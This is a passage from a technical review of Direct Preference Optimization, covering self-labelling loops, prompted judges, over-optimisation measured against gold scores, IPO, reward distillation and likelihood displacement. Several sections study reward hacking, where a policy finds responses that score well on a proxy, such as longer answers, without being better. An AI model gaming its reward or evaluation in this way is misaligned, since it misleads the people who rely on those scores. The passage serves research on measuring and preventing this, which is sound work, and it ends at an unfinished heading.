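| Half | 0.046 | 14.9% | 1,185 |

Without the original pairs and the length penalty on its labels, DICE becomes the plain loop that the DPO paper suggested. That loop scored 13.3 percent, no better than the 13.4 percent from further DPO on the original pairs. Nearly all of DICE's first-round gain therefore depended on correcting the labels' bias towards longer responses. Putting a length penalty in the DPO loss instead of applying it to the labels worked less well, scoring 16.3 percent.

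With the right penalty, the original pairs made little difference in the first round. They made somewhat more difference over two rounds. Including them raised Zephyr's best result from 18.9 to 20.7 percent and Llama's from 26.9 to 27.6 percent. Chen and colleagues tuned the share of original pairs on AlpacaEval 2 itself, but the share that scored best there also scored best, or tied for best, on Arena-Hard.

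A length penalty does not always help. When Kim and colleagues added a small penalty to their method, the average answer after two rounds was about 300 characters shorter, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 16.2 to 14.5 percent.

### Labelling responses that already exist

Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), the threshold method of Lee and colleagues, labels existing responses from UltraChat, a fine-tuning dataset, instead of sampling new ones. Training starts on the labelled pairs and gradually shifts weight to the UltraChat responses.

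SSPO does not use DPO's implicit reward. Its reward is the one from SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference policy:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Lee and colleagues say their starting models were already fine-tuned on UltraChat, so this material is not entirely new to the policy either. The experiment is therefore better evidence about self-training in general than about the question DPO leaves open.

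With 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 UltraChat responses, SSPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7 percent on Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 17.0 for DPO and 18.2 for Spread Preference Annotation. With ten times as many labelled pairs, SSPO reached 30.0 percent, DPO 18.0 and Spread Preference Annotation 19.1. All three methods scored between 7.6 and 7.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are hard to interpret. SSPO scored 20.7 percent with the larger set of labels and DPO scored 13.0 percent. But Kim and colleagues measured 21.4 percent for the same model before any preference training, and Chen and colleagues quote a leaderboard figure of 22.9 percent. Evaluation settings may differ, but SSPO could have outscored DPO only because it damaged the model less.

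A single threshold also requires rewards to be comparable across prompts, which pairwise training does not ensure. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this for explicit reward models that learn individual users' preferences. Suppose a model scores the two responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and the two responses to another prompt 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold between 1 and 100 would label both responses to the first prompt as winners and both to the second as losers. PerSPL adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. SSPO has no such term, so its threshold may partly separate prompts with predictable answers from prompts without them. The loop with two or more responses per prompt avoids the problem because it compares scores only within a prompt.

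SSPO shares the weighting problem of self-made labels. The gradient weight of a winning response with reward $r$ and threshold $\delta$ is proportional to $\sigma(\delta - r)$, which is largest when $r$ is just above $\delta$. Lee and colleagues write that responses far above the threshold receive a strong signal, but their formula implies that the signal weakens as $r$ increases.

### Using trusted labels to estimate the error

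In work on image generators, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, correct the loss for the mistakes of the labeller. Their loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell(\text{synthetic label}) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled pairs}} \big[\ell(\text{human label}) - \ell(\text{synthetic label})\big]$$

The second part uses the $n$ pairs with human labels to measure how much the synthetic labels distort the loss. Subtracting this distortion makes the total correct on average, even if the synthetic labels are poor. The proof assumes that the labeller is independent of the human-labelled pairs. A policy that produces its own labels has already trained on those pairs and tends to agree with their human labels, so the correction shrinks towards zero even though the policy's labels on new pairs may be wrong.

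The experiments used 5,000 pairs of existing images, of which 1,250 kept their human labels. PickScore, an automatic measure of image preference, gave these results:

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on 1,250 human labels | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| DPO with added self-made labels | 21.79 | 22.60 |
| DeDPO with self-made labels | 21.84 | 22.62 |
| DeDPO with labels from the vision-language model Qwen | 21.91 | 22.83 |
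| DPO on 5,000 human labels | 21.88 | 22.84 |

On SDXL, the larger model, self-made labels provided only a small part of the gain from increasing the number of human labels from 1,250 to 5,000, even with the correction. Qwen's labels, which agreed with people on about 80 percent of pairs, provided almost all of it. When Pham and colleagues added synthetic pairs to a fixed set of human labels, ordinary DPO's score peaked at 8,000 pairs and then declined, while DeDPO's stayed roughly level up to 98,000.

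### Implicit rewards and prompted judges

A model can also label its own responses by reading them and giving a verdict in words. "Self-rewarding" language models use this method, which is easy to confuse with the DPO loop. Lin and colleagues, for example, cite work on these models as an example of training on the implicit reward. A prompted judge needs no reference policy or earlier DPO training, and its instructions can name the qualities to look for. The implicit reward is computed only from token probabilities, without instructions or a reading of the finished response.

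Chen and colleagues had the model give each response up to five points using a fixed list of criteria. Such a coarse scale produces ties among good responses, which may be why this scoring helped Llama less than Zephyr. Kim and colleagues instead fine-tuned a judge on their 2,000 labelled pairs to choose the better of two responses. With this judge, the length-controlled win rate reached 9.3 percent after three rounds, barely above the 9.0 percent from DPO alone. Training the judge from the latest policy instead of keeping it fixed made little difference.

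The implicit reward did better than the judge in both studies, but in DICE only because of the length correction. The judge's labels had no length bias to remove, and with Zephyr they gave 15.4 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for uncorrected implicit rewards. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Much stronger models are available in 2026, and they have probably improved judging from instructions more than they would improve a log-ratio between two models.

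### What goes wrong over several rounds

Most of DICE's improvement disappeared in a third round, when the length-controlled win rate fell from 20.7 to 14.0 percent for Zephyr and from 27.6 to 20.6 percent for Llama. Llama also declined when trained on the prompted judge's labels, from 21.8 to 16.9 percent, so the implicit reward is not the only possible cause. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is their fixed set of prompts. Kim and colleagues used new prompts in each round and saw a smaller drop in their third, which fits this explanation, but the two methods differ in many other ways. For Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, Kim and colleagues reported only the first round because later ones brought no clear improvement.

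Repeated sharpening also makes the policy's confidence less informative. If each round reaches its exact optimum and the implicit reward always refers back to the original model, the reward difference $M$ doubles every round. A pair with a predicted preference of 65 percent at first would reach 78 percent after one round and 92 percent after two, without any new evidence. A filter that accepts only labels above 80 percent would reject this pair in the first two rounds and accept it in the third. DICE avoids the doubling by comparing each policy with the previous one, which keeps $M$ the same in this ideal case.

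Kim and colleagues always soften the least confident tenth of the labels, rather than those below a fixed cut-off. This keeps the filter active as confidence grows, but it doesn't soften wrong labels that have high confidence.

### What a decisive test would hold fixed

The 2023 question is about unlabelled prompts, so a test has to change the prompts while keeping everything else the same. Each self-labelling run would start from one DPO policy and use the same number of prompts, responses and training steps, with the same length correction. Varying the labels as well would separate the value of the prompts from the quality of the labeller:

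| Prompts | Labels | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ones, new responses | Implicit reward | The gain from fresh responses alone |
| New ones | Implicit reward | What new prompts add |
| New ones | Explicit reward model trained on the same pairs | What the policy loses by labelling for itself |
| New ones | The original labellers | The most that better labels could achieve |
| Labelled ones, original responses | Original labels, with a smaller $\beta$ | Whether sharpening alone explains the gain |

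DICE provides the first of these runs, and Lin and colleagues provide the two that compare implicit and explicit labels on new prompts. The studies use different models and settings, so subtracting one study's results from the other's would not isolate the benefit of the new prompts.

The new prompts should include some from a different domain, since further UltraFeedback prompts hardly test whether the implicit reward generalises. The final judge should be independent of whoever made the original labels. Each run also needs repeating with different samples of labelled pairs. The three samples that Kim and colleagues tried gave results up to 2.6 points apart, more than twice the gain that Lin and colleagues found from self-made labels.

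## How over-optimisation appears without a reward model

A policy can get worse after too many rounds of self-labelling, or after a single DPO run on human labels that moves it too far from the reference policy. In RLHF, researchers can measure this decline against the fixed reward model. DPO has no reward model, so they first had to decide what to measure.

### Proxy and gold scores in RLHF

The standard measurements of over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge every checkpoint would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of those labels. PPO then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to score well on one proxy, while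 the gold model scored the policy's responses without influencing training.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues described it as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ mainly determines the early improvement, and $b$ the later decline. In the PPO runs, $a$ was about the same for every proxy, but $b$ was smaller for larger proxies, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

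Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the one of $n$ responses with the highest proxy score. The formula $R(d) = d(a - bd)$ worked better for this method. They chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (a KL divergence of about 6), then confirmed it at $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10).

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Simple random errors in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then still raises the gold score, by half as much as the proxy score.

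### What can stand in for the two scores in DPO

The obvious proxy in DPO is the implicit reward, but it changes along with the policy. We can see the consequence by comparing its average over the trained policy's responses with its average over the reference policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

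DPO's implicit reward is defined as a log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy. Because a KL divergence is never negative, every policy scores at least as well on average as the reference policy under its own implicit reward. The trained policy's lead grows as the two policies move apart, even if the trained policy is getting worse. A growing lead therefore shows only that the policy has changed, and researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far optimisation has gone.

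The DPO loss can mislead too. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves this with two policies that choose among three responses:

| | Probability of $y_a$ | Probability of $y_b$ | Probability of $y_c$ | DPO loss | Win rate against the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 69% |
| Policy 2 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 70% |

Policy 1 has a lower loss than policy 2, but it also has a lower win rate and is further from the initial model. Judged by the loss, a training run that moved from policy 2 to policy 1 would look like progress. The example proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

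A gold score is also hard to find. Rafailov and colleagues had one in a 2023 experiment on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier both labelled the preference pairs and supplied the true reward. At equal KL divergence, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO throughout, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

Summaries and dialogue have no such classifier, so researchers use win rates judged by a language model. In the 2023 paper's human study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. But when the instructions did not mention conciseness, it preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A judge with this preference could miss part of the decline in quality when a policy's answers keep getting longer.

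### Win rates on Reddit summaries

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4 win rates as the gold score in their 2024 study of over-optimisation. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They then trained the models on 92,000 comparisons for one epoch using DPO, IPO or SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. With so few posts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so the overall shape of the results is more reliable than any single difference between win rates.

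With all three methods, lowering $\beta$ let the policy move further from the reference policy, which raised the win rate up to a point and then reduced it. A similar pattern appeared within single runs at loose KL budgets, where policies generally did best at the checkpoint after 25 percent of the epoch and then got worse as the KL divergence continued to rise.

A quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates at the batch size of 128, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. The best checkpoint therefore came soon after the warmup ended. The checkpoints were far apart, so the true peak may have been somewhat earlier or later.

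At the same $\beta$, the smallest model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models, had lower win rates and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation.

In RLHF, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. But they used the same size of reward model for both policies. In DPO, a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models were more resistant to over-optimisation in RLHF too. That may explain the difference, although Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

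IPO was more resistant to over-optimisation than DPO or SLiC. It generally kept the policy closer to the reference policy at the same $\beta$, and the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation when trained with IPO. IPO's finite target for the difference between the log-ratios cannot be the only reason for this resistance, because a finite difference also satisfies SLiC's loss, and SLiC behaved much like DPO.

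To test whether the pattern held beyond Pythia and summarisation, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on the HH-RLHF dialogues with DPO and SLiC, but not IPO. The relationship between KL divergence and win rate was similar.

But a lower $\beta$ does not always lead to a higher KL divergence. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), runs with four values of $\beta$ and a fixed learning rate had the highest KL divergence at $\beta = 0.002$, and lower KL divergence at both smaller and larger values. The DPO gradient contains $\beta$ as a factor, so a very small $\beta$ also makes the updates small. Those runs used plain gradient descent. The Pythia runs used RMSProp, which largely cancels the scale of the gradient, so the problem probably affected them less. Still, measuring the KL divergence is safer than inferring it from $\beta$.

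### The fitted curve

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the PPO formula of Gao and colleagues to their results, with the win rate in place of the gold score. To find the peak of $R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$, we set its derivative to zero:

$$R'(d) = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = e^{\,a/b - 1}$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the peak is at $d = e \approx 2.72$, which is a KL divergence of about 7.4. The table compares this curve with a quadratic in $d$ that has its peak at the same place and height, $R(d) = 2d - d^2/e$:

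| KL divergence | $d$ | $d(2 - \log d)$ | $2d - d^2/e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.61 | 2.53 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 2.45 | 2.11 |
| 25 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 0.80 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.00 | −5.31 |

The logarithmic curve rises steeply and falls slowly. Whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, it returns to zero at $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at its peak. The quadratic curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence at its peak.

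The position of the peak is very sensitive to the constants. Reducing $b$ from 1 to 0.8 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20, so a small error in the fit can cause a large error in the estimate of when to stop training.

For the DPO, IPO and SLiC results, the logarithmic formula used for PPO had about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But the best-of-$n$ formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve in $d$, but they don't establish that DPO follows the PPO formula rather than the best-of-$n$ one. The two formulas can also give very different predictions beyond the measured range.

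The formula also doesn't suit win rates perfectly. It starts from zero, but a fine-tuned model already wins some comparisons before preference training. It has no upper limit, although a win rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Gao and colleagues also doubted that the formula holds near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

### Length, accuracy and loss as warning signs

One possible cause of the decline is that policies learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. To test this, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length penalty in the DPO objective. The penalty changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate, but the policy still over-optimised, perhaps more than it did without the penalty.

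They also measured how well the length of a policy's responses to held-out prompts predicted the responses' implicit rewards. Length predicted the implicit reward best in the smallest model, and better at tight KL budgets than at loose ones. They suggest that a policy relies more on simple features, such as length, when it has little capacity or a tight KL budget.

Reliance on length may contribute to over-optimisation but cannot fully explain it. The smallest model relied on length most and also over-optimised most, but win rates declined at loose KL budgets, where length mattered less.

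The usual training statistics did not reliably indicate the decline either, so a developer who watched only these could miss it. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. Among IPO models of the same size, no relationship was visible. The loss was no more useful than the accuracy.

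### The dip in the 2023 paper

The slight dip that prompted the original question appeared in a dialogue experiment. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, trained it with DPO, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the chosen responses in the test set. The policy reached its best win rate quickly. In the figure's caption, they describe the policy's improvement over the dataset's responses as "fairly stable" during training at several sampling temperatures.

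*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) examined this early convergence on the same dataset. Within the first 10 percent of an epoch, the policy's answers grew to almost twice the length of the fine-tuned model's, and its win rate peaked. After that, length and KL divergence kept rising, but the win rate did not improve. With a length penalty, the answers grew little at first and the win rate rose steadily. The paper hypothesises that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the judge's preference for long answers and fails to learn more complex features of good responses.

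Over-optimisation may plausibly explain the dip. The dialogue policy peaked early, as the summarisation policies did, and Gemma-2-2B showed a similar relationship between KL divergence and win rate on the same dialogues. But the 2023 figure shows only win rates, so there is no direct evidence that the dip followed the KL divergence. The dip was also small, and the later study of length describes a plateau instead of a clear decline.

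The length penalty let the dialogue policy keep improving but did not prevent the decline on Reddit summaries, so length may explain more of the dialogue result than of the summarisation result. Settling the question would require repeating the 2023 run with several values of $\beta$, measuring its KL divergence and using a judge without a bias towards long answers.

### Newer and larger models

More recent experiments show larger declines, mostly over several epochs. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons of Reddit summaries with $\beta = 0.01$. GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries of 512 posts with those of the starting model:

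| Epochs of DPO | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% |
| 4 | 34.7% |

The policy was barely better than the starting model after one epoch and clearly worse after two. The starting model was already a capable assistant, so it may have had little to learn from this dataset. That could explain the small initial gain, but not why a second epoch made the summaries so much worse.

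In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several models on UltraFeedback and compared them with their starting models on AlpacaEval 2. They report that, for all their base models, DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped substantially. Their experiments include Yi-34B, but their discussion of the training curves concerns models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

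The peak came much later than in the Pythia experiments, where it could occur within a quarter of an epoch. The datasets, models and training methods all differed. For example, both 2026 studies used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. A peak measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training another.

In one earlier experiment, longer training did no harm. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) used DPO to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid topics it had been told not to mention. The model's success rate rose from 65.6 percent before training to 80.2, 81.2 and 82.8 percent after one, two and three epochs. A high $\beta$ of 0.5 probably limited how far the policy moved. The task is also narrow, and the test measured the same behaviour that the preference pairs taught, so the training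 objective was less likely to diverge from the real goal.

Research on explicit reward models has also examined how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Ten times as many comparisons increase $\log M$ by only 2.3, so the useful KL budget grows very slowly with the amount of data.

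Their theoretical upper bound also covers policies that learn directly from comparisons, as DPO does. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

For the 92,000 comparisons in the Pythia experiments, the logarithm is at most 12.1, so a KL divergence above 12 could not raise this limit further. The DPO policies that Song and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries reached KL divergences of 45 and 69. But the theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Neural networks generalise between similar responses, so 12 is not a literal limit for them.

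### Reward hacking or ordinary overfitting?

A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training examples that do not hold for new ones. In reward hacking, a policy finds responses that score well without being good. Gao and colleagues treat both as cases of optimising a proxy, which in overfitting is the score on a finite training set. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, by contrast, describes over-optimisation in RLHF as a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem. This distinction is hard to apply to DPO, because the policy and the reward are the same network.

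Memorising repeated examples cannot explain the early decline in the Pythia experiments, because the policies saw each comparison only once in an epoch. A rising loss on held-out pairs, the usual sign of overfitting, was also a poor guide to response quality. When Barla and colleagues tracked held-out loss and win rate during DPO training, higher losses often went with better win rates. The win rate peaked at a different checkpoint from the one with the lowest loss, so stopping at the lowest loss would have meant choosing a worse policy. The held-out loss measures how well the policy ranks recorded responses, most of which it would never write.

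Ordinary overfitting also occurs in DPO. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for up to 16 epochs on HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. Between the fourth and eighth epochs, the training loss fell from 0.328 to 0.114, while the test loss rose from 0.682 to 0.734 and test accuracy fell from 57.1 to 54.1 percent. By the eighth epoch, the test loss was higher than the 0.693 that a model would get by giving every preference a probability of 50 percent. Overfitting may also have contributed to the decline that Pipano and colleagues measured over four epochs, since they did not separate it from the effect of moving further from the reference policy.

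Training for more epochs also has different effects in RLHF and DPO. When Gao and colleagues trained a proxy reward model for four epochs instead of one, the gold score did not change. In RLHF, this extra training affects only the reward model, and developers decide separately how far to optimise the policy. In DPO, every further epoch also changes the policy, even if the model has little left to learn from the comparisons.

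DPO cannot hack a reward model the way PPO does, because its training doesn't involve generating responses and scoring them. Training can still indirectly make bad responses more likely, because the DPO loss leaves the probabilities of unseen responses undetermined.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues propose a further mechanism, based on reading DPO as a method that estimates the value of each possible next token. The value of a partly written response then depends on the values of all its continuations, including ones that are missing from the data. If $u(v)$ is the estimated value of continuing with token $v$, the value of the text so far is

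$$V = \beta \log \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\, e^{\,u(v)/\beta}$$

Suppose two continuations are equally likely under the reference policy and both have a true value of 0, but the policy estimates one of them at 1. The value of the text before them should also be 0, but its estimated value is 0.62 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.93 with $\beta = 0.1$, because a small $\beta$ gives the highest estimate nearly all the weight. The error then affects the estimates for earlier tokens in the same way.

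This would explain why over-optimisation is worse at low values of $\beta$. It would also make the decline more like reward hacking than memorisation, since the errors that matter most would be those that overestimate how good a response is. But Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not measure these value estimates in their language models.

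## Why reward margins grow and both responses lose probability

When a DPO run over-optimises, the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses often keeps widening, and the chosen response often becomes less likely than it was before training. The DPO loss permits both changes, but they have different causes, and limiting the margin does not necessarily stop the fall in probability.

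### A single label looks like certainty

Most preference datasets contain one label per pair. Suppose that 70 percent of people would prefer the first of two responses. With many labels and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss would reach its minimum at a log-ratio difference of about 8.5. A single label makes the preference look unanimous, and in three cases out of ten it favours the less popular response. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows:

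| Predicted preference | Margin | Log-ratio difference at $\beta = 0.1$ | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 69 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Raising the modelled probability that the chosen response is preferred from 90 to 99.9 percent triples the log-ratio difference but lowers the loss by only about 0.1. The gradient weight shrinks as this probability rises but never reaches zero.

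Fisch, Zayats and colleagues proved in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) that if no two pairs share a response and each response has its own parameter, the log-ratio difference is infinite at every minimum of the DPO loss, whatever the value of $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ only slows the growth of this difference. Real networks share parameters across responses and training stops after a limited number of steps, so the length of training also acts as regularisation.

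A separate reward model fitted to single labels has the same problem in principle. But developers stop its training while its scores are finite, and policy training then weighs those scores against the KL penalty. DPO does not fit a separate reward model, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives this as a reason why DPO policies can end up under-regularised.

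### A fixed target for the margin

IPO, the method of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, starts from a different objective. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference is the log-odds of winning a comparison, which becomes infinite as the preference approaches 100 percent. IPO maximises the probability of winning instead:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\, y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

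Here $\mu$ is a fixed policy that writes the competing responses, and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. Going from a 90 to a 99 percent chance of winning adds 2.4 to the log-odds but only 0.09 to this objective, so near-certain preferences no longer overwhelm the KL penalty. For recorded pairs, the objective leads to the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

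With $\tau = 0.1$, IPO's target for the log-ratio difference is 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 148. A larger difference raises the loss. If a pair has many labels and 70 percent favour one response, the loss is lowest at a difference of 2. If a pair has only one label, IPO still treats the preference as unanimous, but the target is finite.

According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed on a small synthetic problem that DPO can overfit where IPO does not. IPO was also more resistant to over-optimisation on Reddit summaries, but its loss has two weaknesses.

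IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this does not keep either probability near its reference value. Both can fall a long way while the difference between their log-ratios to the reference stays at a target such as 5.

Fisch and colleagues identified the other weakness, which arises when comparisons overlap. Suppose that $y_3$ beats $y_2$ and $y_2$ beats $y_1$. With a target of 5 for each pair, IPO places $y_3$ above $y_1$ by 10. Adding the consistent observation that $y_3$ beats $y_1$ should increase confidence in this order, but it also sets a target of 5 for that pair, so the gap shrinks to 6.7.

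### Targets from a reward model

Reward distillation, the method of Fisch and colleagues, gives each pair its own target. They train an explicit reward model on the preference pairs and score every recorded response once. They then fit the policy so that the difference between its two implicit rewards, $\Delta\hat r_\theta$, matches the difference between the two scores, $\Delta r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta\hat r_\theta - \Delta r)^2\big]$$

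If the reward model scores two responses 1.5 and 0.3 and $\beta = 0.1$, the target for the log-ratio difference is 12. If the scores are nearly equal, the target is near zero, whichever response the labeller picked. IPO is the special case in which every chosen response has a reward of 1 and every rejected response has a reward of 0. The reward model can be larger than the policy, and training needs no new samples from the policy.

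Fisch and colleagues proved that the policy that minimises this loss is the optimal RLHF policy if the training pairs cover all possible responses. Their experiments reused the recorded pairs, which cover far from all of them. The loss still depends only on differences within those pairs, so it constrains the probability of unseen responses no more than DPO does.

They tested the method on Reddit summaries with PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model. An "oracle" reward model relabelled all the pairs and later judged the policies. The longer summary won 61 percent of the relabelled pairs, and they built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which that share ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Distillation scored significantly higher than both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won at most half the time. It also beat both when the share was above 60 percent.

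Distillation's advantage over DPO almost disappeared on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which the researchers had not biased. Against the fine-tuned starting model, distillation won 65.6 percent of comparisons and DPO won 64.2 percent. When the two were compared directly, each won 48.2 percent and the rest were ties. Distillation seems most useful when the preference data are biased. The experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from finite margins and how much from the reward model's better generalisation.

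### How the chosen response loses probability

The reward margin can grow while both responses become less likely. If the chosen response falls to half its reference probability and the rejected one to a hundredth, the log-ratio difference is 3.9 and the loss has fallen. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example if they mean the opposite.

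Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, long responses, the number of training examples or the initial fine-tuning. Razin, Malladi and colleagues removed most of these possible causes by training on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows the probability of the chosen token before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten prompts:

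| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

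When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant the opposite. The same happened with IPO and with models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning.

The cause lies in how training moves the hidden representation. The gradient pushes it towards the chosen token's row of the unembedding matrix and away from the rejected token's row. Whatever the two rows have in common cancels out. Suppose each row has two invented features, one for how strongly the word denies something and one for how plain it is. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then $(2,1) - (3,0) = (-1,1)$, and moving the representation by this amount has the following effects:

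| Token | Features | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Training raises the odds of "No" over "Never" from 8 to 59, which lowers the loss. But "Never" is the stronger denial, so moving the hidden representation away from "Never" also moves it away from denial, and "Yes" gains the most probability. Training also changes the rows, and that change alone would make the chosen token more likely. Displacement occurs when the movement of the hidden representation outweighs this effect.

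Longer responses add a further problem, because the words that two responses share cannot widen the margin. Fisch and colleagues analysed a simple language model that draws each word independently from the same distribution. With a vocabulary of four words, all equally likely at first, the chosen response might be "the cat sat" and the rejected one "the dog sat". Training raises the logit of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". When each has changed by 1, the probability of the chosen response has risen from 1.6 to 2.1 percent. When each has changed by 3, it has fallen to 0.2 percent, and "cat cat cat" has a probability of 75 percent.

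### From refusals to compliance

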